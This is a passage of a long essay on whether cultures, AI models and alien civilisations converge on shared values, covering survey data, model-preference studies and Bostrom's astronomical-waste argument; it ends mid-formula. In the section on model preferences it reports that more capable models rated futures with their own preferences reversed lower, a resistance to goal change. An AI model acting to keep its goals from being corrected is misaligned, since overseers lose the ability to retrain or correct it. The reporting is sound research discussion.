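In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes how historical evidence could test whether cultures drift towards a moral truth or their values only wander. Suppose a culture's values consist of 26 settings, such as how much it prizes racial equality or sexual purity, each between −1 and +1. If values only wander, no position on a setting should be hard to leave, and trends in one culture should not match trends in another. If cultures instead drift towards a moral truth,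 and the truth about one setting is +0.8, cultures near +0.8 should stay there or soon return, and a culture at −0.6 should rise slowly, with some relapses.

Schwitzgebel thinks the test would ideally use centuries or millennia of data from many cultures. Even then, something other than truth could explain a consistent trend. One of his readers suggested capitalism, which might move history in a consistent direction that has nothing to do with morality. Another pointed out that a random process with momentum can look like steady progress for a long time.

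### Forty years of the World Values Survey

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked representative samples of adults in about a hundred countries about religion, family, work and tolerance. Forethought cites its best-known finding, that societies tend to move from traditional to secular values as they industrialise. As their economies become knowledge-based, they tend to care less about survival and more about self-expression, which includes personal freedom and tolerance of unusual ways of life.

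Despite this shift, countries' values became less alike between 1981 and 2022. The data cover 406,185 respondents in the 76 countries that took part at least twice, and 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven rounds. After all the questions were put on a common scale, the standard deviation of the countries' average answers tended to rise over time for 27 of the 40.

Attitudes to homosexuality, euthanasia, children's obedience, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion diverged most. From the first survey round to the last, the spread between countries grew by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience. The gap widened mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

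Both findings can be true because countries can change in the same direction while growing further apart. Income per head in both Canada and Hong Kong rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 two decades later. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

A gap of this kind might eventually close. Canada can't go above 1, so Hong Kong would catch up if it kept moving. But a difference in speed can't explain why some countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

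Most of the widening also happened early. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Meanwhile, neighbouring countries grew more alike. The standardised association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the seventh. This looks more like Bostrom's small number of clusters than convergence on a single set of values, though forty years is far too short to show that the clusters are stable. The survey questions are also mostly about how people should live together now, and people in different countries who disagree about divorce might still want much the same distant future.

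### Three explanations of past agreement

Over a longer period, moral views have converged on some large questions. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, and most dictatorships pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre two centuries ago. If people reached these views by reasoning well, more reasoning might bring further agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three other explanations for the convergence in their Forethought essay.

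Liberal values may have spread because the countries that happened to hold them became powerful. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. If this explanation is right, power will also determine which values spread in the future. The inhabitants of another planet would come to agree on the values of their own dominant culture, and there would be no reason to expect those values to match ours.

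Another possibility is that shared economic conditions favour certain values. Perhaps industrial societies do better when they educate everyone and let people choose their own work. If so, civilisations in similar conditions would have similar values even if they never met, but those values would change when the conditions did. For example, if machines did all the work, a society could neglect most of its people without becoming poorer, and might have one less reason to value equality. The civilisations would also be agreeing on means rather than final goals, as the paperclip and staple societies do when they ban theft.

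The survey partly supports this explanation. Over the four decades, similar wealth was the strongest correlate of similar values between countries. But it can't be the whole explanation, since values in Canada and Hong Kong diverged while incomes rose in both.

The third explanation is pressure to conform. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church in the nineteenth century, and the US federal government pressed the Church hard to end it. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against polygamy, and today most Mormons disapprove of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain, which weakens a popular example of progress through moral argument.

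If conformity explains past agreement, we should expect more agreement among groups that trade with or fear one another, and none between civilisations that never meet. Neighbouring countries have grown more alike, which fits this, though they also share religions and histories. It is less clear whether agreement lasts once the pressure stops. Mormons today don't seem to be waiting for a chance to bring polygamy back, so people can come to sincerely hold a view they adopted under threat. Conformity can therefore produce lasting agreement on final goals, including almost any goal a powerful neighbour wants to impose.

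Even real moral progress might not continue. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many past reforms happened because the people who suffered from an injustice protested and organised against it. Chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed to enjoy servitude, or people who will never exist unless someone decides to create them. The questions that matter most for a very large future are often about beings who can't protest for themselves.

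### Philosophers

Philosophers reflect for a living, so their opinions are a slightly better guide to how further thought affects people's views. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed them in 2009 and 2020 in the PhilPapers surveys. One question was about three families of ethical theory. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, deontologists think some acts are wrong even when the results are good, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The table gives the shares that accepted or leaned towards each.

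| View | 2009 (931 respondents) | 2020 (1,785 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 26% | 32% |
| Consequentialism | 24% | 31% |
| Virtue ethics | 18% | 37% |

Virtue ethics went from last place in 2009 to first in 2020. In 2009 about a third of respondents gave some other answer, such as being undecided or accepting a mixture. The later survey let people endorse several views at once and reached a wider group of philosophers, so the rise doesn't mean that a fifth of the profession changed its mind. No theory had a majority in either survey. By contrast, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism in 2009 and 62% did in 2020, so many philosophers agree that there is a moral truth while disagreeing about what it is.

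If careful thought led strongly towards one ethical theory, we would expect some sign of agreement among people who have studied ethics for decades. The lack of it is evidence against rapid convergence, but much weaker evidence against convergence after a million years or among people with far better minds. Academic careers also reward new objections more than agreement. The question was about theories of right action, so a deontologist and a consequentialist could give different answers and still hope for the same kind of world.

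### Do more capable models agree more?

Language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of human writing. Several companies in different countries build them, and the models can answer the same thousands of questions in an afternoon. "Preference" here means only a stable tendency to choose one option over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared 23 models using 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, in both orders and over many pairs. From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome. They treated the utility of outcome *x* as a bell curve with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*),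 so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ turns a standardised gap into a probability. With equal means the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the gap grows.

Each model then has a list of 500 utilities. Mazeika and colleagues compared these lists and found that they were more alike among models that scored higher on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. They call this "utility convergence" and suspect that it comes from training on overlapping text. More capable models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, which fits Bostrom's argument that agents will try to keep their goals from being changed.

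Some of the convergence may be an effect of noise. Mazeika and colleagues also found that weaker models were less decisive and more often had preferences that ran in a circle. Noisy preference lists look different even when the underlying preferences are the same. The observed correlation between two lists is roughly the true one multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ measure how reproducible each list is. If the true correlation between two models is 0.9, we would observe 0.45 when both lists have a reproducibility of 0.5, and about 0.86 when both have a reproducibility of 0.95. The apparent convergence would then show only that better models answer more consistently. *Value Portrait* (2025), which tested 44 models, fits this reading. Smaller models gave similar scores to every value, while larger ones from the same family had more distinct profiles.

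Other tests show less convergence. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) inferred the priorities of more than 20 models from their choices in dilemmas. The companies' leading models all ranked privacy first or second, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it tenth and eleventh. Neither a model's capability nor letting it reason for longer before answering made much difference to its priorities. Longer reasoning is the closest any of these tests comes to reflection, but working longer on a dilemma is very different from reconsidering one's values.

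### Choices with consequences

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, criticise the method of *Utility Engineering* because nothing depends on a model's answer. A model that says it would prefer a kayak never gets one. They also regard many of the outcomes as abstract or unrealistic. In their own experiments, 20 models from 10 providers chose between two tasks and then had to start the one they picked.

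The models were fairly similar in which kinds of question they chose to answer. For a typical pair of models, the rank correlation across ten categories was about 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They tended to choose questions that involved explaining concepts and to avoid those that called for ethical judgements or product recommendations. However, Wang and colleagues built the questions in one category from what models write when free to write anything. Nearly every model ranked that category first, which probably raised the correlation.

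Agreement was weaker for realistic work tasks from nine sectors of the economy, at about 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of models hardly agreed. Models tended to agree more with others of similar capability. This is compatible with preferences changing as capability grows, but it doesn't show that strong models agree with one another more than weak ones do. Wang and colleagues did confirm that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

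*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking agreement. The researchers turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed one of ten basic values, such as security, benevolence or power. Five American and five Chinese models chose the values in almost identical proportions, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. The correlations between pairs drawn from 47 people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

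This contrast exaggerates how much people differ. Most of the models answered 15,000 questions, while each person answered a little over 100. Someone with no preference among the ten values would pick each about 11 times in 107 questions, give or take 3, so chance alone would make two such people look different. Huang and colleagues found that the average across the 47 people correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. The models may have learned the typical human answer, or one option may often have been the most sensible advice.

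It's also unclear how well the measured preferences predict what models do elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* on seven models, and the estimated utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the estimate. But its main finding is a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *STONIC* (2026) compared three ways of ranking a model's values across 17 model configurations. Rankings based on separate ratings had a typical correlation of 0.73 with those based on forced choices, but only 0.43 with those based on free answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared the models' descriptions of themselves with 151 people's ratings of their behaviour, and found an average correlation of 0.09.

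People's choices also differ somewhat from the values they profess. In the study by Huang and colleagues, professed and chosen values correlated at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. To show that models share final goals, researchers would need evidence that the models favour the same things across different kinds of choice and act accordingly, not just that they give matching answers to one kind of question.

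### Asking models about alien norms

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* reports a project testing models on questions more closely related to the long-term future. It uses Bostrom's idea of a "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have the most influence over the universe as a whole. Their preferences might amount to norms for everyone else. The models included versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and the open models Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and OLMo 3.1. Each model was given 30 scenarios and had to choose whether to favour human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the cosmic host's norms.

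The model families had different defaults. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly favoured human welfare and GPT-5.1 mostly favoured reducing suffering. Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18% of the time, compared with 3–7% for the Claude Opus models and 0–11% for the GPT models. Nearly every model except Gemini ranked the cosmic answer last.

The project then put a long statement of principles, or "constitution", into the prompt. A simulated parliament of six ethical outlooks had drafted it, and one version gave the cosmic host a weight of 90%. With that version, Gemini 3 Pro's share of cosmic answers rose from 18% to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6's share changed by only 3 percentage points, about one scenario in 30. In a separate debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be more sympathetic to the cosmic host had almost conceded after about 24 turns.

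These defaults are attractors only in the loose sense that a model returns to them when a prompt pushes it away. They don't show that different histories lead to the same goals, and the differences between model families suggest that a company's training choices matter. Even those differences may not last, since the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave answers closer to those of Claude and GPT. The results are also preliminary. Most tests used three runs per scenario and some used only one. Language models wrote the scenarios, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and myth, so a model might just be giving the usual ending to a familiar kind of story.

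### Why twenty models are not twenty civilisations

Even if later tests found that all capable models agreed perfectly, in what they chose as well as in what they said, this would be weak evidence that civilisations that developed separately would agree. The models learned from much of the same writing, so their agreement could come from that shared source.

If shared sources make the answers of any two models correlate at *ρ*, a standard statistical formula implies that averaging *n* models is about as precise as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 20 models and *ρ* = 0.8, that is about 1.2 independent models. Adding another thousand would raise it only to 1.25.

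Companies also train their models further to be helpful and inoffensive, and Huang and colleagues attribute the agreement they found to this training. Wang and colleagues think some shared preferences, such as a dislike of real estate tasks, have no obvious cause in what companies reward. Such preferences could still come from the training text the models share.

The values the models agree on also point to the source of their agreement. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of earlier tests, models that answer questions from the World Values Survey generally prefer self-expression values to survival values and lean towards Western liberal values. People disagree about these values, and rich Western countries have moved away from the rest of the world on them.

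The tests would be better evidence about other civilisations if much of human writing recorded lessons that any civilisation would learn, such as what happens to communities that tolerate theft. Researchers could investigate this by training models on separate bodies of text, such as Chinese and European writing from before the two regions had much contact. If the models' preferences grew more alike as the models became more capable, shared text could not be the reason. But humans would still have written both collections, and no such experiment can include writing by another intelligent species.

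## Whether other civilisations would use the universe as we would

If humanity died out, another civilisation might eventually settle the galaxies our descendants would have reached, so how bad our extinction would be depends partly on what that civilisation would do with them.

Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) divides the problem into two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that other space-faring civilisations would claim most of the resources within our reach whether or not humanity spreads into space. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that humanity's space-faring civilisation would produce about as much expected value (the probability-weighted average over possible outcomes) from each unit of resources as the others would. Riché thinks that if both hold, people who care about the distant future should worry less about whether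 humanity reaches space and more about what it would do there.

### The replacement calculation

Let the value of humanity's future be 1 if our descendants settle space. Suppose that, if they don't, another civilisation uses the same resources with probability *p* and produces a fraction *r* of that value. The expected value after human extinction is then *pr*, so the expected loss from extinction is 1 − *pr*.

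| Chance of replacement, *p* | Value produced by the replacement, *r* | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

The third row uses the figures that Riché (2025) adopts in *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI*, where he rounds the loss to 25%. In the last row, the replacement does as much harm as we would have done good, so extinction is worse than if nobody had replaced us.

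Convergence on goals that we would endorse moves *r* towards 1, but the loss is still at least 1 − *p*, because shared goals don't help if no other civilisation is there to pursue them.

Even a small chance of convergence can raise *r* a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every civilisation achieves a value of 1 under convergence, while without it, by human standards, humans achieve 0.1 and aliens achieve 0.001. If convergence is impossible, *r* is 0.01. If it has a 10% chance, the expected value is 0.19 for humans and about 0.10 for aliens, so *r* rises to 0.53. The increase is large because much of humanity's expected value comes from the scenario in which aliens would do equally well. This calculation puts the value in both scenarios on one scale, which is as debatable here as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about power.

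A commenter asked whether replacement could reduce the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten, and Riché agreed that on present estimates it could not. Someone who thought preventing a pandemic was a hundred times as valuable as their next-best project would therefore still choose to prevent it.

The calculation also assumes that extinction leaves the resources free for other civilisations. If a superintelligent machine killed everyone and then spread through space, it would take galaxies that those civilisations could have used. If it made nothing of value there, the loss would be 1 instead of about 0.25. Riché therefore wants some researchers to work on making AI systems less likely to colonise space if attempts to give them good goals fail.

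### Whether anyone would replace us

Nobody has detected another civilisation, so estimates of *p* come from models. According to Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022), S. Jay Olson began modelling the distribution of expanding civilisations in 2015, using only how often they appear and how fast they spread. Robin Hanson and colleagues later based a model of the whole universe on the fact that we see no such civilisations.

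In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché (2025) estimates the share of our resources that other civilisations would take if we did not. Riché's best guess is 84%, from Tristan Cook's 2022 model, and a cautious figure is 64%, from Lukas Finnveden's 2019 model.

Both figures depend on a disputed theory of choice. Under causal decision theory you consider only what your act would cause, while under evidential decision theory you also consider what it would be evidence for. In a large enough universe there may be exact copies of you, and your choice is strong evidence about theirs. Crowded universes contain many more copies than empty ones, so someone who reasons evidentially gives them more weight.

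To see how much this matters, suppose that two kinds of universe are equally likely. In an empty one, a civilisation like ours gets 100 galaxies, and nobody would take them if it died out. In a crowded one, it gets only 10, and its neighbours would take them all. A causal reasoner counts the galaxies of one civilisation across the two cases and concludes that others would take 10 out of 110, or 9%. Now suppose that the crowded universe contains 100 copies of our civilisation and the empty one contains only one. An evidential reasoner counts the galaxies of every copy, which makes 1,000 in the crowded universe and 100 in the empty one, and concludes that others would take 1,000 out of 1,100, or 91%.

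Riché accepts that the saturation hypothesis is mostly wrong under purely causal reasoning. Anyone who rejects evidential decision theory should therefore use a *p* much lower than 84%, at least for aliens.

Another intelligent species might also evolve on Earth and replace us, since the planet should stay habitable for another one or two billion years. This possibility doesn't depend on evidential reasoning. In a 2023 exchange that Riché quotes, MacAskill said that one could reasonably give a 90% chance to a technological species evolving after us and a 90% chance to aliens settling the systems we would have settled. If these chances were independent, and if any later species on Earth also went into space, *p* would be 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. Toby Ord replied that he thought it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect. Even if replacements come, they may arrive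 after some of the resources have decayed.

### What every space-faring species has in common

The case for a high *r* begins with how hard it is to reach space early. In a March 2025 post, Riché describes a series of races that a civilisation's ancestors must win for it to end up with a large share of the universe. Their chemistry has to produce complex life quickly, and carbon and water look like the best candidates. Their planet has to be big enough to stay geologically active and keep its air, but not so big that a thick atmosphere blocks the light. One species has to dominate the planet, and Riché expects it to live on land, hunt, cooperate in groups and be unusually good at learning from others.

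Competition continues within the species. Regions with good farmland, energy and transport outgrow the rest, and countries that value science and economic freedom overtake those that don't. Finally, a few companies and individuals gain control over the machines that will settle space. Riché guesses that between 10 and 10,000 people may shape most of what Earth's descendants do.

All these species would also face similar social problems. A society can't build anything large if everyone leaves the work to others, and it can't delegate work if nobody is honest. Riché therefore expects norms of fairness, reciprocity and honesty to be common among civilisations that reach space.

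These constraints seem to apply much more to a civilisation's abilities and working rules than to its final goals. The paperclip and staple societies would satisfy all of them. The last race may even make civilisations less alike. If ten people decide what a civilisation does with its galaxies, its future depends heavily on their quirks, whereas the average view of ten billion people would be much more predictable. Riché claims only that the values of successful aliens are more constrained than people usually suppose, and his post sets aside the arguments against similarity.

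### Similar on average

Riché's main argument for similarity is that we know too little to expect a difference. He starts from the Mediocrity Principle, under which we treat ourselves as typical until we have evidence that we are not. His introduction to the series quotes evidence on both sides. Brian Tomasik suspected that humans are unusually compassionate, so a random replacement would probably be less so, though bonobos might do better than us. Anthony DiGiovanni noted that people have gradually extended moral concern to other tribes and some animals, but have also invented factory farming and commit more planned aggression than other primates.

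Even if we knew that humans were kinder than most species, we would know little about how kindness today affects the use of galaxies in a billion years. Riché thinks this uncertainty reduces the expected differences between civilisations. He guesses that other civilisations would produce 95–99% as much value per unit of resources as ours, and uses 90% in his calculation to be cautious.

Civilisations could do different things even if *r* is near 1. Suppose each civilisation has an even chance of filling its galaxies with joyful lives, worth 1, or with lifeless monuments, worth 0, and nobody can tell in advance which it will choose. Each has an expected value of 0.5, so *r* is 1, yet half of all pairs would make opposite choices. The replacement calculation requires only that the expected values be equal, which they can be just because we can't predict what each civilisation will choose. The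 calculation therefore doesn't support the idea that reflection leads civilisations to shared goals.

Anti-realists have a reason to expect more value from a civilisation descended from us than from an unrelated one, even if they don't know what either would do. If value depends on our own idealised values, our descendants are more likely to share them. Finnveden made this point in 2019, but allowed that some convergence among goals might weaken it.

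Riché answers that he is writing for people who are impartial between species. He thinks that if they value something only because humans value it, they should give equal weight to whatever aliens value. On that view, *r* would be close to 1. But someone who wants joyful lives because she thinks joy is good, not because humans like it, has no reason to value monuments as much.

Another objection is that we can influence what humans do with the future but not what aliens do. A commenter asked whether we should assume that the aliens' future is worth *V*, the current value of ours, or the higher value ours could reach after a great effort. Riché replied that the choice matters little as long as the difference is below about 1%. This is in tension with his advice to work on improving humanity's use of space. If such work raised the value of our future by a quarter and a typical alien civilisation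 did nothing similar, *r* would fall from 1 to 0.8. With *p* at 0.84, the loss from extinction would roughly double, from 0.16 to 0.33.

### Selection for patience

Civilisations could also come to resemble one another because some values gain resources and others lose them, even if nobody reflects. Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that this competition rewards patience, whereas many people expect it to reward selfishness.

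He compares an agent who wants to fill the universe with happy people and one who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If both plan far ahead, both will first protect themselves and gather resources, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies. The altruist won't just make a few people happy while the other takes everything, so competition between them gives selfishness no particular advantage.

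Those who care most about the distant future have an advantage. Suppose one family reinvests enough for its wealth to grow by 3% a year, while another spends more and its wealth grows by 2%. If they started equal, after a thousand years the patient family would be about 17,000 times as rich. Christiano expects the same in politics, where some people use their influence to shape the next century while others use it to win today. He concludes that short-term self-interest will eventually have little influence.

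Christiano has to explain why evolution hasn't already filled the world with patient altruists. He answers that animals rarely plan backwards from distant goals, and that parents can't choose their children's values. A foundation also has trouble passing on its values, because each new employee brings in those of the wider population. He thinks machine intelligence could change this if its makers can set its goals directly.

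But patience is not a final goal, so this argument alone doesn't show what the winners would want. Christiano guesses that people's long-term values would move fairly close together as they reflect. He expects a bargain among them to be worse than his own ideal by perhaps a factor of 10, but probably not by a factor of 1,000. He also thinks altruists would create most of the value even if they held only 1% of the resources, because few others would be trying to create it.

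Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, objects that fanatics are patient too. He models competing groups with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

d*x*<sub>*i*</sub>/d*t* = *x*<sub>*i*</sub>(*f*<sub>*i*</sub> − *f̄*)

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of the population in group *i*, *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the rate at which that group spreads, and *f̄* is the average rate. A group's share grows when it spreads faster than average. If patient people with good values start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5 while everyone else spreads at 1, they reach about 60% after ten steps.

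The result changes if one fanatical group starts at 0.2% and spreads at a rate of 1.8. The well-meaning group rises to just over 20% at about the eighth step, then shrinks to about 1% by the twentieth, when nearly everyone else is a fanatic. Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to stay ahead for that long, but he finds it equally implausible that well-meaning people would always outpace every such group. He adds that thoughtful people who care about the distant future may hesitate to act because they know how badly a bold plan could go wrong.

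Competition may also change how altruism works in practice. Overcoming Bias' *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* suggests that altruism in successful strategies usually serves to assert prestige or secure deals that benefit both sides. It also suggests that people may gain more influence by joining strong alliances than by working alone. An altruist who spends centuries compromising with her allies might be hard to distinguish from a loyal member who never cared about anyone else.

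### Whether a true morality would win

A moral realist might hope that successful civilisations will find the moral truth and follow it. Jim Buhler's *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference to what will happen* (2023) lists seven conditions for this. Three are that a moral truth exists, can be known and is accepted, and these resemble Häggström's Moral Realism Tall Order. The other four are that a civilisation finds something it takes for the truth, is right about it, acts on it successfully and never drifts away from it. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of all seven holding would be about 48%. They are probably not independent, since a civilisation wise enough to find the truth may also be good at acting on it.

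Buhler's stronger argument is that having true values may not help a civilisation compete. In his example, Denmark wants as much good and as little bad as possible, while France wants only territory. The Danes must use some of their resources to make sure their colonies don't create terrible suffering. The French can use everything for expansion, so they get more land. If the same happens in space, many civilisations might find the moral truth and still control very little of it.

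Wei Dai replied that a civilisation might not be able to become powerful without doing philosophy and caring about the results. Philosophy gave the West logic and science, for instance, and skill at philosophy might also lead to moral truths. Buhler admitted that he hadn't seriously considered this, but thought it would require Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to be almost completely false. That seems too strong, since Dai's argument requires only that minds that become powerful tend to do philosophy and care about the results, which the thesis doesn't rule out. A commenter made a more damaging objection, pointing out that science made the West powerful but not good, since its rise involved genocide and colonisation.

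Selection for expansion may be weak. Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, expects competition within a civilisation to matter much more than competition between civilisations, unless values become locked in early. He also describes Carl Shulman's 2012 counter-argument that agents who want rich, happy lives would expand nearly as fast as agents who want only to expand, because they could take the territory first and fill it with happy people later. The speed of light may also limit the advantage of expanding faster. If two civilisations start spreading towards each other at the same time, one at 99% of the speed of light and the other at 99.9%, the slower one still gets 49.8% of the distance between them.

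Hanson argued in 1998 that settlers at the edge of an expanding civilisation would come to value whatever keeps them at the edge. One of Buhler's commenters replied that the great majority of the population will eventually live far behind the edge, where long-term survival and careful use of materials may matter more than speed. So even a single civilisation might hold different values at its edge and in its interior.

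### When similar behaviour has different value

Although *r* measures how replaceable we are, it doesn't measure how much our future is worth. Suppose selection is strong after all, and every civilisation ends up wanting little except more territory. Then *r* is close to 1 because they are all equally bad. If each achieves 1% of what it could have, and *p* is 0.5, our extinction would lose half of that 1%. If civilisations instead converged on good goals and each achieved its full potential, *r* and the share lost would be the same, but the loss would be a hundred times as large.

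Aliens might also have complex behaviour like ours without being conscious, as an astrobiologist who commented on Riché's introduction pointed out. On views that value only conscious experience, *r* would then be 0.

Riché replies that if consciousness has little effect on behaviour, being conscious ourselves gives us little reason to expect our artificial descendants to be more conscious than those of the aliens. If it has a large effect, evolution probably favoured it, and other intelligent species are likely to have it too. The first half of this reply is weaker than the second, because people who know from their own case that consciousness exists might deliberately build conscious successors, and beings who had never had an experience would be less likely to think of it. The astrobiologist was not persuaded, and said that with a whole universe at stake he would want to test the aliens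 with a perfect theory of consciousness before relying on them.

He also thought the subject too speculative to guide large donations, and preferred to leave aliens out of the calculation. But leaving them out means setting *pr* to 0, which is also a guess about aliens. Another commenter added that if we have no idea what aliens would do, we can't claim to know whether preventing human extinction makes the universe better or worse.

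## Spend resources now or later: a plan reversed by new considerations

Suppose a civilisation has finished reflecting and settled on one final goal, as much valuable life as possible. It still has to decide how fast to spread through space, how much risk to take and when to use the resources it finds there. Three papers published between 2003 and 2019 changed which plan looked best three times, while the goal stayed the same.

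### Crucial considerations and deliberation ladders

In his 2014 talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom describes a hiker who is fine-tuning her route through a forest and working out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load. She then notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose, so the needle may have been pointing anywhere and her adjustments are worthless. The loose magnet is a crucial consideration because it may mean she should walk in a completely different direction.

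Bostrom defines a crucial consideration more exactly for someone with a fixed standard of value. Such a person adopts large subgoals, such as faster technological progress, because she expects them to do well by her standard. A crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of achieving one of those subgoals without changing the standard.

These considerations often come in sequences that favour first one choice and then the other, which Bostrom calls deliberation ladders. For example, you decide to vote for the better candidate, then realise that one vote almost never decides an election. But a president affects millions of lives, so even a one in several million chance of deciding the election may make voting worthwhile. Yet in a close election about half the voters choose the wrong candidate, which suggests that the candidates are about equally good or that voters are poor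 judges. You think you judge better than most people, but then remember that nearly everyone thinks the same of themselves. Bostrom adds several more steps and sees no reason to think he has found the last one.

His other example is whether to give extra money to nanotechnology, which would build things with molecular precision. Parts of the example come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

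| Consideration | Extra funding? |
|---|---|
| It could transform medicine, manufacturing and energy | Yes |
| It could produce weapons that threaten everyone | No |
| Somebody will develop it anyway, perhaps somebody irresponsible | Yes |
| Responsible groups already lead, and going faster leaves them less time to prepare | No |
| Serious preparation starts only when a large project does, and a project that starts early runs for longer | Yes |
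| Superintelligence or widespread surveillance would reduce the danger if it came first | No |
| Campaigning against funding would alienate the scientists whose help everyone needs | Don't oppose it |

Bostrom thinks people who want to maximise welfare everywhere and for all time are especially likely to meet such ladders. Billions of people have tried to live an ordinary good life and have learned basics such as the need to eat, but nobody has tried to fill a galaxy with happy lives. The goal can also be hard to state precisely, for instance if the universe is infinite. It makes even tiny improvements difficult to judge. Bostrom imagines a secretary in a computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everybody time. The list's main effect might be to bring advanced AI slightly closer, which he thinks could leave the world worse off in expectation.

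He says he has no clear answer for people who suspect that more such considerations remain undiscovered. He suggests that they avoid hasty actions, especially irreversible ones, and put more effort into looking for what they have missed. When a new argument seems to change everything, he would have them adjust their estimates by less than it appears to warrant, since other arguments that seem equally important keep turning up. They can hedge between moral theories by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Someone who is partly selfish might also give her own interests more weight until her altruistic plans stop reversing. For civilisation, he would put learning to use power wisely ahead of gaining more of it.

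### What a second of delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the observation that stars are heating empty space, and that a more advanced civilisation could use their energy to support people living worthwhile lives. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. A planet-sized computer that ran on the output of one star might perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10<sup>17</sup> or fewer. The number of human minds that the supercluster could support at once is therefore

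10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup>

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives. A century contains about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10<sup>29</sup>.

For readers who doubt that a computer could support a person, Bostrom repeats the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. The result is 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time and more than 10<sup>13</sup> lives lost per second. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had earlier estimated 10<sup>46</sup> lives per century from how fast the universe is becoming disordered. Bostrom thought this figure unsuitable as a lower bound because it holds only if a civilisation could put all the lost order to good use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

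The argument applies to anyone, utilitarian or not, who thinks that additional good lives keep adding value and that it matters little when those lives are lived. This holds whether they think a good life consists of pleasure, friendship, achievement or noble character. They all seem to share the instrumental goal of developing the technology for settling space as quickly as possible. Bringing settlement forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity.

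According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom used the phrase for what we would lose by delaying space settlement, but later writers often use it for what we would lose if humanity never settled space at all.

### Why safety outweighs speed

Bostrom reverses the plan in the same paper because a catastrophe that destroyed humanity, or permanently ruined its prospects, would mean losing the whole future, not just its first part.

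To compare the two losses, suppose that the resources last for *T* = 1 billion years and go to waste at an even rate. Let *p* be the probability that humanity survives to use them, and let *d* be the length of the delay. The expected share of the possible value is then

*V* = *p*(1 − *d*/*T*)

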